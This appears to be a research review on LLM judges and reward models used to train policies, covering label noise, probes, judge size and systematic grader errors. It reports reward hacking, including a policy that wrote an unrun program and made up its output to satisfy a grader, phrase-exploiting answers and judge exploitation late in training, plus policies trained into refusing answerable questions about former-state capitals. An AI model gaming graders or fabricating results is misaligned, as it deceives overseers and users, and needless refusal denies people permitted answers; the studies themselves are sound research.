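On the general questions, written verdicts improved much more with size (from 0.370 to 0.888) than the probe did (from 0.802 to 0.914). The probe on the smallest model slightly beat the 4B model's written verdicts on these questions, and it also beat the 8B model's written verdicts on the science questions.

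When the small models' written verdicts were wrong, they were usually too lenient. On the science questions, the 1.7B model wrongly accepted a criterion in 33.7% of its decisions and wrongly rejected a criterion in 4.2%. One question asked for the main process that releases energy in stars, and the answer was the fusion of hydrogen into helium. A criterion required the answer to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The model's written verdict accepted the criterion even though the answer doesn't explain this, while the probe on the same model rejected it. Like position bias, this leniency overrides the content. In 7.8% of decisions, the written verdict was right and the probe was wrong.

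*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers a general explanation for results like these. It argues that evaluating an answer takes much less capacity than writing one, since the evaluator only has to spot inconsistencies and errors, and that the middle layers of a small model already contain the information needed. Yang and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B was better at writing a good and a bad answer on request than at telling them apart, which seems to contradict this argument. But they only got its verdicts by prompting, and a probe of its middle layers might have done better.

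### How much of the probe's lead is hidden knowledge

The probe had some advantages that have little to do with the model's knowledge. It was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and scored against them, so it could learn GPT-4o's particular standards, which the prompted judges were never shown. Members of the research team checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. Xie and colleagues also tuned the probability above which the probe accepts a criterion, but left the cutoff for the "Yes" and "No" probabilities at even odds. A stricter cutoff alone might have recovered part of the difference for a judge whose main fault is leniency.

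Some of the signal may also be shallow. In the 1.7B model, a probe on the first layer, where little processing has happened, already scored 0.738 on the science questions, against 0.833 for the layer that the researchers' selection procedure chose. Half of the answers in that set are reference answers and half come from a single 4B model, so a probe could score fairly well by learning to tell the two apart. Adding answers from two other models lowered the 1.7B probe's score to 0.741. Written verdicts scored 0.394 on this harder set, so the probe kept most of its lead.

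Fine-tuning the whole model to write verdicts gave less predictable results than using a probe. On the general questions, fine-tuning raised the 1.7B model's score from 0.518 to 0.902 but lowered the 8B model's from 0.888 to 0.846.

### Gains per doubling

Dividing each gain by the number of times the parameter count doubles puts these results on a common scale, the gain per doubling. The scores still measure different things, so comparisons are fair only between rows from the same study.

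| Study | Labelers | Trained to judge? | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4B to 27B | No | 2.5 |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4B to 27B | Fine-tuned | 1.0 |
| Xie and colleagues, general | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | No | 13.9 |
| Xie and colleagues, general | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Probe | 3.0 |
| Xie and colleagues, science | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | No | 5.2 |
| Xie and colleagues, science | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Probe | 1.9 |
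| Afzali and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | Yes | 0.8 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Yes | 2.0 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, 1B to 8B | Yes | 4.0 |

When a study tested the same models with and without training, training cut the accuracy gained per doubling of model size by more than half. But trained labelers don't always improve more slowly with size than untrained ones. The Llama models, trained on 26 million pairs, gained 4.0 points per doubling, more than some untrained labelers did.

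### What it takes to reach a small model's knowledge

A small model can hold more information about answer quality than its prompted verdicts show, but extracting it reliably in these experiments required labels from people or a stronger model. Methods that need no labels had mixed results. Reading the "Yes" and "No" probabilities raised the 0.6B model's score from 0.370 to 0.582 on the general questions, but only from 0.413 to 0.433 on the science ones.

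The number of labels can be small. The 1.7B probe reached 0.805 with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers to 100 science questions, and 0.834 with 1,000 questions. Cao and colleagues got a similar benefit without changing the model. They asked each judge to compare the two answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, and used reference labels to fit a weight for each quality. With 256 labels per dataset, this raised the 4B model from 63.8% to 67.8%, while fine-tuning on the same labels raised it only to 65.7%.

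A developer whose policy is more capable than any available labeler could therefore collect a few hundred human labels and train a probe on them to get better verdicts from a small model. This only works on tasks where people can tell good answers from bad ones, because otherwise the developer would have no trustworthy labels for training the probe or checking whether it works.

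## Why can a labeler that is often wrong still improve a policy?

Training combines many of a labeler's judgments, so a labeler can be wrong on three or four pairs in ten and still improve the policy. It only has to favor the better answer more often than the worse one, as long as its mistakes don't follow a pattern. If they do, the policy can learn the pattern, so even a labeler that is right 90% of the time can make the policy worse.

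### The gain from choosing between two answers

Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's answers are good and the rest are bad. The policy writes two answers to a question and the labeler picks one. If both are good or both are bad, the choice makes no difference. The remaining pairs, a share $2p(1-p)$ of the total, contain one good answer and one bad one. If the labeler picks the good answer in these mixed pairs with probability $a$, the share of good answers among its picks is

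$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)a = p + p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

The last term is the gain. If a policy's answers are good half the time and a labeler is right on 70% of mixed pairs, the gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, so 60% of the chosen answers are good. If the policy's answers are already good 90% of the time, the same labeler raises the share only to 93.6%, because few pairs are mixed. The share stays the same when $a = 0.5$ and falls when $a$ is lower.

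The factor $2a-1$ is the share of the best possible gain that the labeler achieves, so a labeler that is right 70% of the time gets 40% of the gain a perfect one would. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this share directly, using prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. A judge recovered 61.2% of the gain from perfect selection when it compared two answers side by side, but only 21.1% when it scored each answer separately. By the formula, these shares correspond to accuracies of about 81% and 61%.

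The other factor, $p(1-p)$, is zero for a policy that never writes a good answer, so even a perfect labeler can't help it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limit in a mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which training can make good answers more frequent only if the policy already produces them occasionally.

Rad and colleagues studied graders that accept or reject one answer at a time. Their model depends on $J$, the share of good answers that the grader accepts minus the share of bad ones. If such a grader had to choose between a good answer and a bad one, breaking ties at random, it would pick the good one with probability $a = (1+J)/2$, so $J = 2a-1$. In their model, the policy improves if $J$ is positive, stays the same if $J$ is zero and gets worse if $J$ is negative. They trained a 3B model to write Python programs, corrupting the test results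 by different amounts, and found the same switch from learning to unlearning.

### What random errors do to the labels

Now suppose that clean labels would favor answer A over answer B with probability $q$, and that each label is flipped at random with probability $e$. The noisy labels favor A with probability

$$q' = (1-e)q + e(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

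As long as $e$ is below one half, the better answer stays ahead, but its lead shrinks to $1-2e$ times its original size. If $q$ is 0.8 and 30% of the labels are flipped, $q'$ is 0.62. A reward model would score A 1.39 points above B if fitted to the clean labels and 0.49 points above if fitted to the noisy ones. *ROPO* (2024) proves the same relationship for DPO and treats it as a weakness, since the trained policy ends up with weaker preferences than it should have.

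More labels can make up for a smaller lead. Count each label as +1 if it favors the better answer and −1 if it doesn't, so that the average label is $2a-1$. Averaging $n$ labels leaves this signal unchanged and divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. For two labelers to give the same signal-to-noise ratio, the numbers of pairs they label must therefore be in inverse proportion to the squares of their signals. PaLM 2 XS's accuracy of 62.7% on summaries gives a signal of 0.254, and PaLM 2 Large's 78.0% gives 0.56. The ratio is

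$$\left(\frac{0.56}{0.254}\right)^2 \approx 4.9$$

On this estimate, XS's labels for all 92,000 pairs in the dataset are worth about 19,000 of Large's. This assumes that the noise in a single pair is equally large for both labelers, which is reasonable if most of the noise comes from the many ways two summaries can differ besides quality. If wrong labels were the only noise, each of Large's labels would be worth 6.6 of XS's.

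Random mistakes by the human raters wouldn't change the ratio of 4.9, because they would shrink both measured signals by the same factor. The bigger assumption is that the labelers' own errors are random. This is partly true for XS, since much of its inaccuracy comes from position bias, which is unrelated to the summaries' content.

### Reward models can average out some of the errors

Lee and colleagues' reward models fit this account. The XS and Large labelers were 15.3 points apart in accuracy, but the reward models trained on their labels were only 7.8 points apart (66.4% for XS and 74.2% for Large). Measured by $2a-1$, XS's labels had 45% as much signal as Large's, and its reward model had 68% as much.

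XS's reward model scored higher than XS itself, but this doesn't show that it was more accurate, because Lee and colleagues tested the two on different sets of pairs. They tested the labelers only on pairs where the human raters had been confident, and the reward models on separate held-out pairs. The held-out pairs may well have been harder, since Large's reward model scored below Large. If so, XS's reward model improved on its labeler by more than the scores suggest.

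Reward-model accuracy also doesn't reliably predict which policy will be better. Lee and colleagues used Large to label the summaries with two prompts, a simple one and a detailed one that also asked for reasoning. The simple prompt gave less accurate labels (76.1% vs. 78.0%), but the reward model trained on them was more accurate (77.9% vs. 74.2%). Human raters still preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

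### Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human preferences after flipping a random share of the labels. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved with 16% of labels flipped for an 86-million-parameter model and 33% for a 2B model. The formula puts the halfway point at 25%. Accuracy fell little, dropping less than one point with 10% of labels flipped, and the smaller model was still above 61% with 30% flipped.

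Other experiments found that reward models tolerate a lot of noise. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models of several sizes kept most of their accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a Llama 3.1 8B reward model's scores on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing scores about 0.5. The model scored 0.804 with a quarter of its training labels replaced by arbitrary ones, 0.757 with half replaced and 0.532 with all replaced.

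Policies can tolerate random errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders in reinforcement learning. In one, by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of math problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of its training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards for only 30% of questions were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

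In Rad and colleagues' model, random errors change how quickly the policy improves but not where it ends up. In practice, though, training stops after a fixed number of steps, and many recipes penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point. When the reward signal is weaker, the penalty stops the policy sooner, so longer training may not make up the difference. With $J = 0.3$, Rad and colleagues' policy solved 14.6% of the programming problems when the grader's errors were mostly wrong acceptances and 16.0% with a different mix of errors, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

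Real labelers make more errors on close pairs. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, doing so on the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while doing so on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. A real labeler therefore probably needs more than the estimated 4.9 times as many pairs, unless training gives less weight to the labels the labeler was unsure about.

With half the labels flipped, the labels carried no information about which answer was better, and Wu's reward models relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39. Wu then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers to the same prompt. As the number of answers grew, the model trained on pure noise gave its selections higher scores, but the clean reward model scored them no better than random picks.

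### When errors follow a pattern

The selection formula treats $a$ as fixed, but a policy that learns which answers the labeler wrongly prefers will produce more of them, and $a$ will fall. Suppose one labeler is right on 70% of mixed pairs and makes random errors. Another prefers any answer that opens with a certain phrase and otherwise always picks the good answer. At the start, 10% of the bad answers and none of the good ones open with the phrase, so the second labeler is right on 90% of mixed pairs. After each round, the policy produces each kind of answer in the proportion that the labeler picked it.

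| Rounds of selection | Good answers, 70% labeler with random errors | Good answers, 90% labeler with a patterned error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 77% |
| 3 | 78% | 66% |
| 4 | 85% | 44% |
| 5 | 90% | 19% |

The second labeler is better for two rounds. But selection also favors the phrase, which opens 5% of answers at the start and 81% after five rounds. By then, the labeler is wrong on almost every mixed pair.

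In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this behavior in real training. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a grader whose only errors were ones they had planted. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something in the question or the answer.

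Random grading errors mostly just slowed the policies' learning. A grader that rejected correct answers in one common format had the same effect, because the policies switched to another format. Wrongly accepting answers did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi's review reports final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean grader, 64.3% with one that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python".

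The two words had such different effects because the policies learned different habits along with them. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote out a program, didn't run it and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues also found that a grader's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, because a policy could collapse even when the grader had wrongly accepted very few of the policy's first answers. Gupta and Joshi similarly concluded from the 58 studies that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate.

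### Twelve answers about former states

Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced errors, whereas *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied the errors that judges make on their own, in 814 training runs. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, learned to answer trivia questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only when the policy was more likely to be right than wrong.

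The main judges were open models of 8B to 13B with no access to the correct answers. The usual setting accepts any answer the judge rates as more likely right than wrong. At that setting, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that policies hardly learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter, and the strictest setting accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

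The effect of wrong verdicts on single answers barely carried over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a grader that rewarded an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all wrong answers. After training, it rewarded about 84% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only about 35% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorized the rewarded answers one question at a time.

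Correct verdicts didn't generalize much either. Training with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training with a grader that had no outside knowledge. These policies were also no better at choosing which questions to answer than the untrained model was when it wrote 32 answers to each question and abstained where they disagreed most.

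Llama did generalize from the judge's verdicts when they applied to a whole kind of question. Of the 750 training questions in one set, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and a strict 9B Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before, including those of the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, although none of these questions had appeared in training. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused, so training hadn't erased the answers.

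The judge had rated "Rome" as 96% likely to be correct for the Roman Republic, but at this setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. Strictness explains some of the loss. When Yue and Vance rejected correct answers at random until Llama abstained as often as it had with this judge, Llama still stopped answering about half of the questions about former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, they copied another judge's strict verdicts and changed only those twelve. Llama refused to answer 31% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when all twelve were accepted, 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all were rejected. With a grader as lenient as the answer key, changing the same twelve verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

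The policy also amplified its judges' bias against questions about the capitals of former states into something close to a rule. Depending on the judge, Llama refused between 62% and 95% of the questions of this kind that its own judge would have accepted.

Overall figures would not have shown the problem, because the judges changed which questions the policies refused but barely changed how many. For every hundred new questions, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections.

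### Voting removes only independent errors

If labelers make independent errors, a majority vote corrects many of them. If five labelers were each right 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right 84% of the time. But the judges that Yue and Vance tested made similar mistakes. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

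A majority of five judges was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but at the strictest setting it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. After training on its verdicts, the Qwen policy refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 95%. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case of shared errors, in which nine leading models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes.

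Training a policy on its own votes worked better. Yue and Vance had each untrained policy answer every training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, policies trained this way, without a judge or labels, scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the answer key. They refused to answer roughly one in ten questions about the capitals of former states.

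This method depends on the policy being right when it is consistent. Qwen was overconfident on one dataset, where its answers were right half the time only when 29 of its 32 answers to a question agreed. Training on its own votes there left it 3.4 points behind training with the answer key. A stricter cutoff of 27 fixed this, but finding the right cutoff takes some labeled questions. The answer key was also flawed. On another dataset, grading with it marked more than a third of the correct answers wrong, and four of the six Qwen policies trained with it ended up saying "I don't know" to everything. Better graders did help, since policies trained with Sonnet as the judge scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on their own votes.

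### A judge's size doesn't reveal its pattern

Yue and Vance's judges were close in size but did very different amounts of damage. When the judges' acceptance rates matched the answer key's, Llama lost 42% of the former-state capitals with the 9B Qwen judge and 38% with a 12B Mistral judge, but 3% with a 12B Gemma judge and 7% with a 13B OLMo judge. Results also varied between runs, from 10% to 68% for the Qwen judge, but that spread doesn't track size either. The policies lost none of these capitals with Sonnet as the judge, so a much stronger judge can avoid a blind spot that smaller ones share.

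Large models can still make serious systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which models judged answers that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama 3 70B wrongly accepted 80.6% of these answers, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, and GPT-4o 14.6%.

When a developer's policy is more capable than any available labeler, random errors are less of a worry than patterned ones, since more labels can make up for many random errors. Patterned errors grow as training goes on, and a stronger policy is probably more likely to find them. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy can't exploit a judge's mistake if it is too weak to produce the answers the judge wrongly accepts.

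Yue and Vance suggest a check before training. The developer collects the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, has the judge grade them, and counts the rejections in each category of question. Most of these answers are correct, so if the judge rejects most of them in one category, the policy is likely to stop answering those questions correctly. The check needs no labels, but it works only if the categories are narrow enough. In their data, capital questions as a group had the lowest rejection rate of the ten categories they counted for Llama, because most of them were about familiar present-day countries.

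## Does a larger labeler train a better policy?

A larger labeler usually trains a better policy, and the gain can continue even when the labeler is already larger than the policy. In several experiments, the benefit levels off when the labeler reaches roughly 24 to 32 billion parameters. A labeler's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. In two studies, the most accurate labeler on such a test trained a worse policy than a less accurate one.

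### Judges from 0.6B to 14B

Raychev and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used online DPO to train Qwen3 policies to write stories. In this method, the policy repeatedly writes pairs of stories, a judge picks the better story in each pair, and each batch of choices updates the policy. They trained a 4B policy with judges of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, and used a 4B judge to train policies of four sizes, from 0.6B to 8B.

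There were two kinds of judge at each size. Answer-only judges learned to give a verdict immediately by imitating the 32B gold evaluator's verdicts. Reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first and were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded final verdicts that matched the gold evaluator's.

Every ten training steps, Raychev and colleagues collected stories from the policy, and the gold evaluator compared them with stories from other stages and other runs. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If version $i$ of a policy has rating $R_i$ and version $j$ has rating $R_j$, the chance that the gold evaluator prefers a story by $i$ is

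$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

A 100-point rating lead means a 64% win rate. The table gives the 4B policy's highest rating with each of five judges and the average of its five highest, which depends less on one lucky checkpoint.

| Judge for the 4B policy | Peak Elo | Average of five best |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, answer-only | 1488 | 1467 |
| 8B, answer-only | 1549 | 1513 |
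| 14B, answer-only | 1719 | 1630 |
| 8B, reasoning | 1507 | 1488 |
| 14B, reasoning | 1451 | 1437 |

With answer-only judges, the policy kept improving as the judge grew larger than the policy. At their peaks, the policy trained by the 14B judge would beat the one trained by the 4B judge 79% of the time. Larger reasoning judges also trained better policies overall, but the trend was less regular, and the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

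The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator on more held-out story pairs than the answer-only judges at every size. Yet the answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 126 Elo at the peak. The exception was the smallest policy, 0.6B, with a 4B judge. When Raychev and colleagues resampled the gold evaluator's comparisons, five of the eight gaps stayed clearly different from zero, all in favor of the answer-only judge.

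Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains by the end of training, an average of 130 Elo compared with 60 for the other policies. In a separate tournament, a 4B policy trained by a 4B reasoning judge reached a gold evaluator rating of 803 at step 320, then fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972. That pattern is typical of judge exploitation, although Raychev and colleagues did not identify what the policy was exploiting. With the same judge, the 8B policy peaked around step 130, and the two smallest policies were still near their best when the run ended.

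### The older result for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured this rise and fall for reward models. Their gold evaluator was a 6B reward model. It labeled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. They then trained a 1.2B policy against each small reward model and tracked its score from the gold one. The gold score followed the formula

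$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$, the policy's distance from its starting point, is the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly exploitation eats into the gain. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. If a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when $d$ is 4.5. With a larger reward model, the policy can therefore train for longer before it starts getting worse, and it reaches a higher gold score.

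Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried a 6B policy. It started from a higher level than the 1.2B policy and gained less from the training, but it did not exploit the reward model more at the same distance from its starting point. That seems to conflict with the early peak of Raychev and colleagues' 8B policy. The results may be compatible, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps rather than distance, and a larger policy may move further in each step.

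### What a doubling is worth

To summarize their runs, Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the policies' Elo ratings. Written with base-2 logarithms, so that each slope is the gain from one doubling, it is

$$Y = b_0 + b_P \log_2 P + b_R \log_2 R$$

where $Y$ is the average of a run's five best ratings, $P$ the policy's size and $R$ the judge's size. The formula has separate coefficients for the two kinds of judge. With answer-only judges, doubling the judge added 136 Elo and doubling the policy added 176. By the win-rate formula, a policy whose judge is twice as large would win about 69% of the time, and a policy that is itself twice as large would win about 73%. With reasoning judges, the two gains were almost equal, at 116 for the judge and 119 for the policy. Fitting peak ratings instead gives 145 and 186 for answer-only judges.

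These slopes suggest that extra parameters help slightly more in the policy than in an answer-only judge. In a direct comparison, an 8B policy with a 4B answer-only judge averaged 1645 over its five best checkpoints, while a 4B policy with an 8B judge averaged 1513. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy with the 8B judge did better, averaging 1488 against 1402. The two set-ups have the same total number of parameters but use different amounts of compute, since a reasoning judge writes far more text per verdict.

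The fit explains 95% of the variation in the ratings, but it fits three parameters to only eight runs for each kind of judge. Those runs vary one size at a time, so no run combines, for example, an 8B policy with a 14B judge. The formula assumes that doubling the judge's size helps every policy equally, and the data can't test that assumption. Finding out whether a larger policy needs a larger judge would require running the missing combinations.

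Elo also rose less evenly with judge size than the straight line implies. The fit predicts a gain of about 245 Elo from a 4B to a 14B answer-only judge, which is 1.8 doublings. The five-best average rose by 163, and only 46 of that came between 4B and 8B. Judges probably improved faster with size at the small end of the range.

Each setting had a single training run, and the gold evaluator that scored the policies also chose their best checkpoints. All the models, including the gold evaluator, belong to the Qwen3 family, and the evaluator is an answer-only model. A 14B answer-only judge may therefore train a higher-rated policy partly because its preferences resemble the evaluator's. High ratings also don't guarantee varied writing, since in one setting 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

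Raychev and colleagues also used a second evaluator, the much larger Qwen3-235B, on 80 pairs of stories. It preferred the story from the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 pairs (52.5%), which can't be distinguished from an even split. They used it only to compare the two kinds of judge, not judges of different sizes, so the measured effect of doubling the judge's size depends entirely on the first evaluator.

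Other choices had effects as large as several doublings of the judge's size. A 4B answer-only judge that had not been trained on the gold evaluator's labels took a 4B policy to a peak of 476 Elo, and the same judge took it to 961 after training on those labels. At the fitted rate, that 485 Elo gain exceeds the gain from three doublings of the judge, though the comparison is rough because these ratings come from a separate tournament. The DPO constant that controls how closely the policy stays near its starting point had an even larger effect. Peak ratings ranged from about 380 to 1122 across the values tested, and looser settings generally did better.

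### Where the benefit levels off

The largest judge in that sweep had 14B parameters. Other experiments used larger judges on a different kind of judging task and found little gain beyond about 30B.

In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions. Each question came with a checklist of criteria, each worth a number of points, and a judge decided which criteria an answer met. Early in training, the policy also saw part of the checklist while writing, which helped it find good answers. The researchers trained a policy with each of five judges and scored the policies on HealthBench-500, a set of 500 held-out medical conversations, and on LLMEval-Med, another medical test. They also measured each judge's agreement with human experts on 940 criteria using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

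| Judge | Agreement with experts (kappa) | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same model as the policy | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, mixture of experts | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, mixture of experts | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

Increasing the judge's size from 7B to 32B raised the policy's HealthBench-500 score by 11 points, and judges larger than 32B added almost nothing more. When the policy's own starting model acted as the judge, it produced about two thirds of the largest judge's gain on HealthBench-500 and about half on LLMEval-Med. Zhou and colleagues don't say why the 30B judge did so much worse than the 32B one. The 30B judge is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters on each token, but gpt-oss-120B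 is also a mixture of experts and trained as good a policy as the 32B judge did. The 30B judge cut judging time from 60 seconds per training step to 18.

The quality of the checklist mattered about as much as the size of the judge. When Zhou and colleagues randomly deleted half of the criteria and kept the 32B judge, the policy's score fell from 56.4 to 48.1, a slightly bigger loss than from switching to the 30B judge. When they reversed the sign of every criterion's points, so that training rewarded bad answers, the score fell to 8.2.

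In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found no advantage for larger judges. The smallest judge was a 32B model, the same size as the policy, Qwen2.5-32B. Each judge applied the same criteria to the policy's answers during training. ArenaHard is a set of difficult user requests, and PLawBench tests legal reasoning.

| Judge | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
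|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the evaluator, which should have favored the policy it had trained, but that policy was never the best. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Sonnet tended to reward longer answers, and that more of the answers from the policy it trained then hit the length limit.

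They attribute the tie to the criteria, which already contained most of the knowledge that judging required. A judge applying the criterion "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" only has to check whether the explanation is there, while one applying "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" has to know whether the explanation is accurate. Four judges agreed with a fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, more closely on criteria of the first kind (average kappa 0.72) than on the second (0.61), though only 59 verdicts were of the second kind.

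Larger models' judgment still reached the policy through the criteria, which Qwen3-235B wrote before training began by comparing the policy's answers with those of stronger models. A developer with no stronger model would have to get equally specific criteria from people or from models of the policy's size, and this comparison included neither option.

The third sweep, in *RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026), used a much smaller policy, a network trained from scratch to search a graph of facts for evidence that answers a question. After each search, a language model graded the policy's path as a success, relevant or a failure. Mikhaylov and colleagues tried Mistral judges with 8B, 24B and 128B parameters, then measured how many questions a separate model could answer from the evidence each policy found.

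The policy trained by the 8B judge did worse than a rule-based search. The 24B judge's policy did better than the search, and the 128B judge's policy was only marginally better still. The 8B judge also graded most leniently and the 128B judge most strictly, which fits the leniency of small judges in Xie and colleagues' tests. The differences in performance are small, though. On the 150 test questions, the 24B judge's policy scored 0.697 and the rule-based search 0.673, a gap of between three and four questions.

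One reason the gains from a larger judge level off is that no judge can do better than getting every verdict right. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 27B judge built by their company to train a 1.7B policy on competition math problems, without showing the judge the answer key. Training with the judge raised the policy's accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8%, and training with the answer key raised it to 76.9%. On problems like these, a larger judge could hardly have added anything. On problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the policy reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, but that gap was within the noise.

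Their logs suggest another reason. The policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and in 57% of these groups the answers were either all right or all wrong, so a better judge could add almost nothing. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their judge with a 27B model of the same kind that gave its verdict through next-word probabilities. When only one of the eight answers was right, their judge picked it 59.3% of the time, against 52.3% for the 27B model. The policy their judge trained scored only 1.3 points higher, a difference that could be chance.

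These sweeps are consistent with the result from Raychev and colleagues, whose 14B judge was smaller than the size at which gains in the sweeps leveled off. Cao and colleagues' untrained judges also stopped becoming more accurate in this range, at 27B. But the tasks differ too. A better judge has less room to help when checking an answer against a list of specific criteria, or a math solution for correctness, than when deciding which of two stories is better.

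### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

Several of the same studies show that the labeler with the highest accuracy on a fixed test doesn't always train the best policy. A developer who skips these sweeps and picks a labeler by its test accuracy may therefore choose the wrong one.

Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at seven points during its training and trained a policy with each version. The judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on held-out pairs rose from 59.7% to 82.3% across these versions, but the version saved after 250 steps, with 79.2% agreement, trained a better policy than the final version. Each policy was trained once, on 40,000 prompts instead of the 90,000 used in the main runs.

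The mathematics of DPO gives one reason why this can happen. For a pair of answers, let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the better answer than of the worse one, relative to its starting point. With a correct label the loss is $\ell_{+} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and with a wrong one it is $\ell_{-} = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\beta$ is now the DPO constant. A wrong label therefore changes the update by

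$$\nabla \ell_{-} - \nabla \ell_{+} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

The size and direction of the policy's change depend on the pair. Test accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes move the policy much further than others. Training also dropped a pair if the judge's verdicts in the two orders canceled out, so two judges with the same accuracy can train the policy on different pairs. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure how much of the gap it accounts for.

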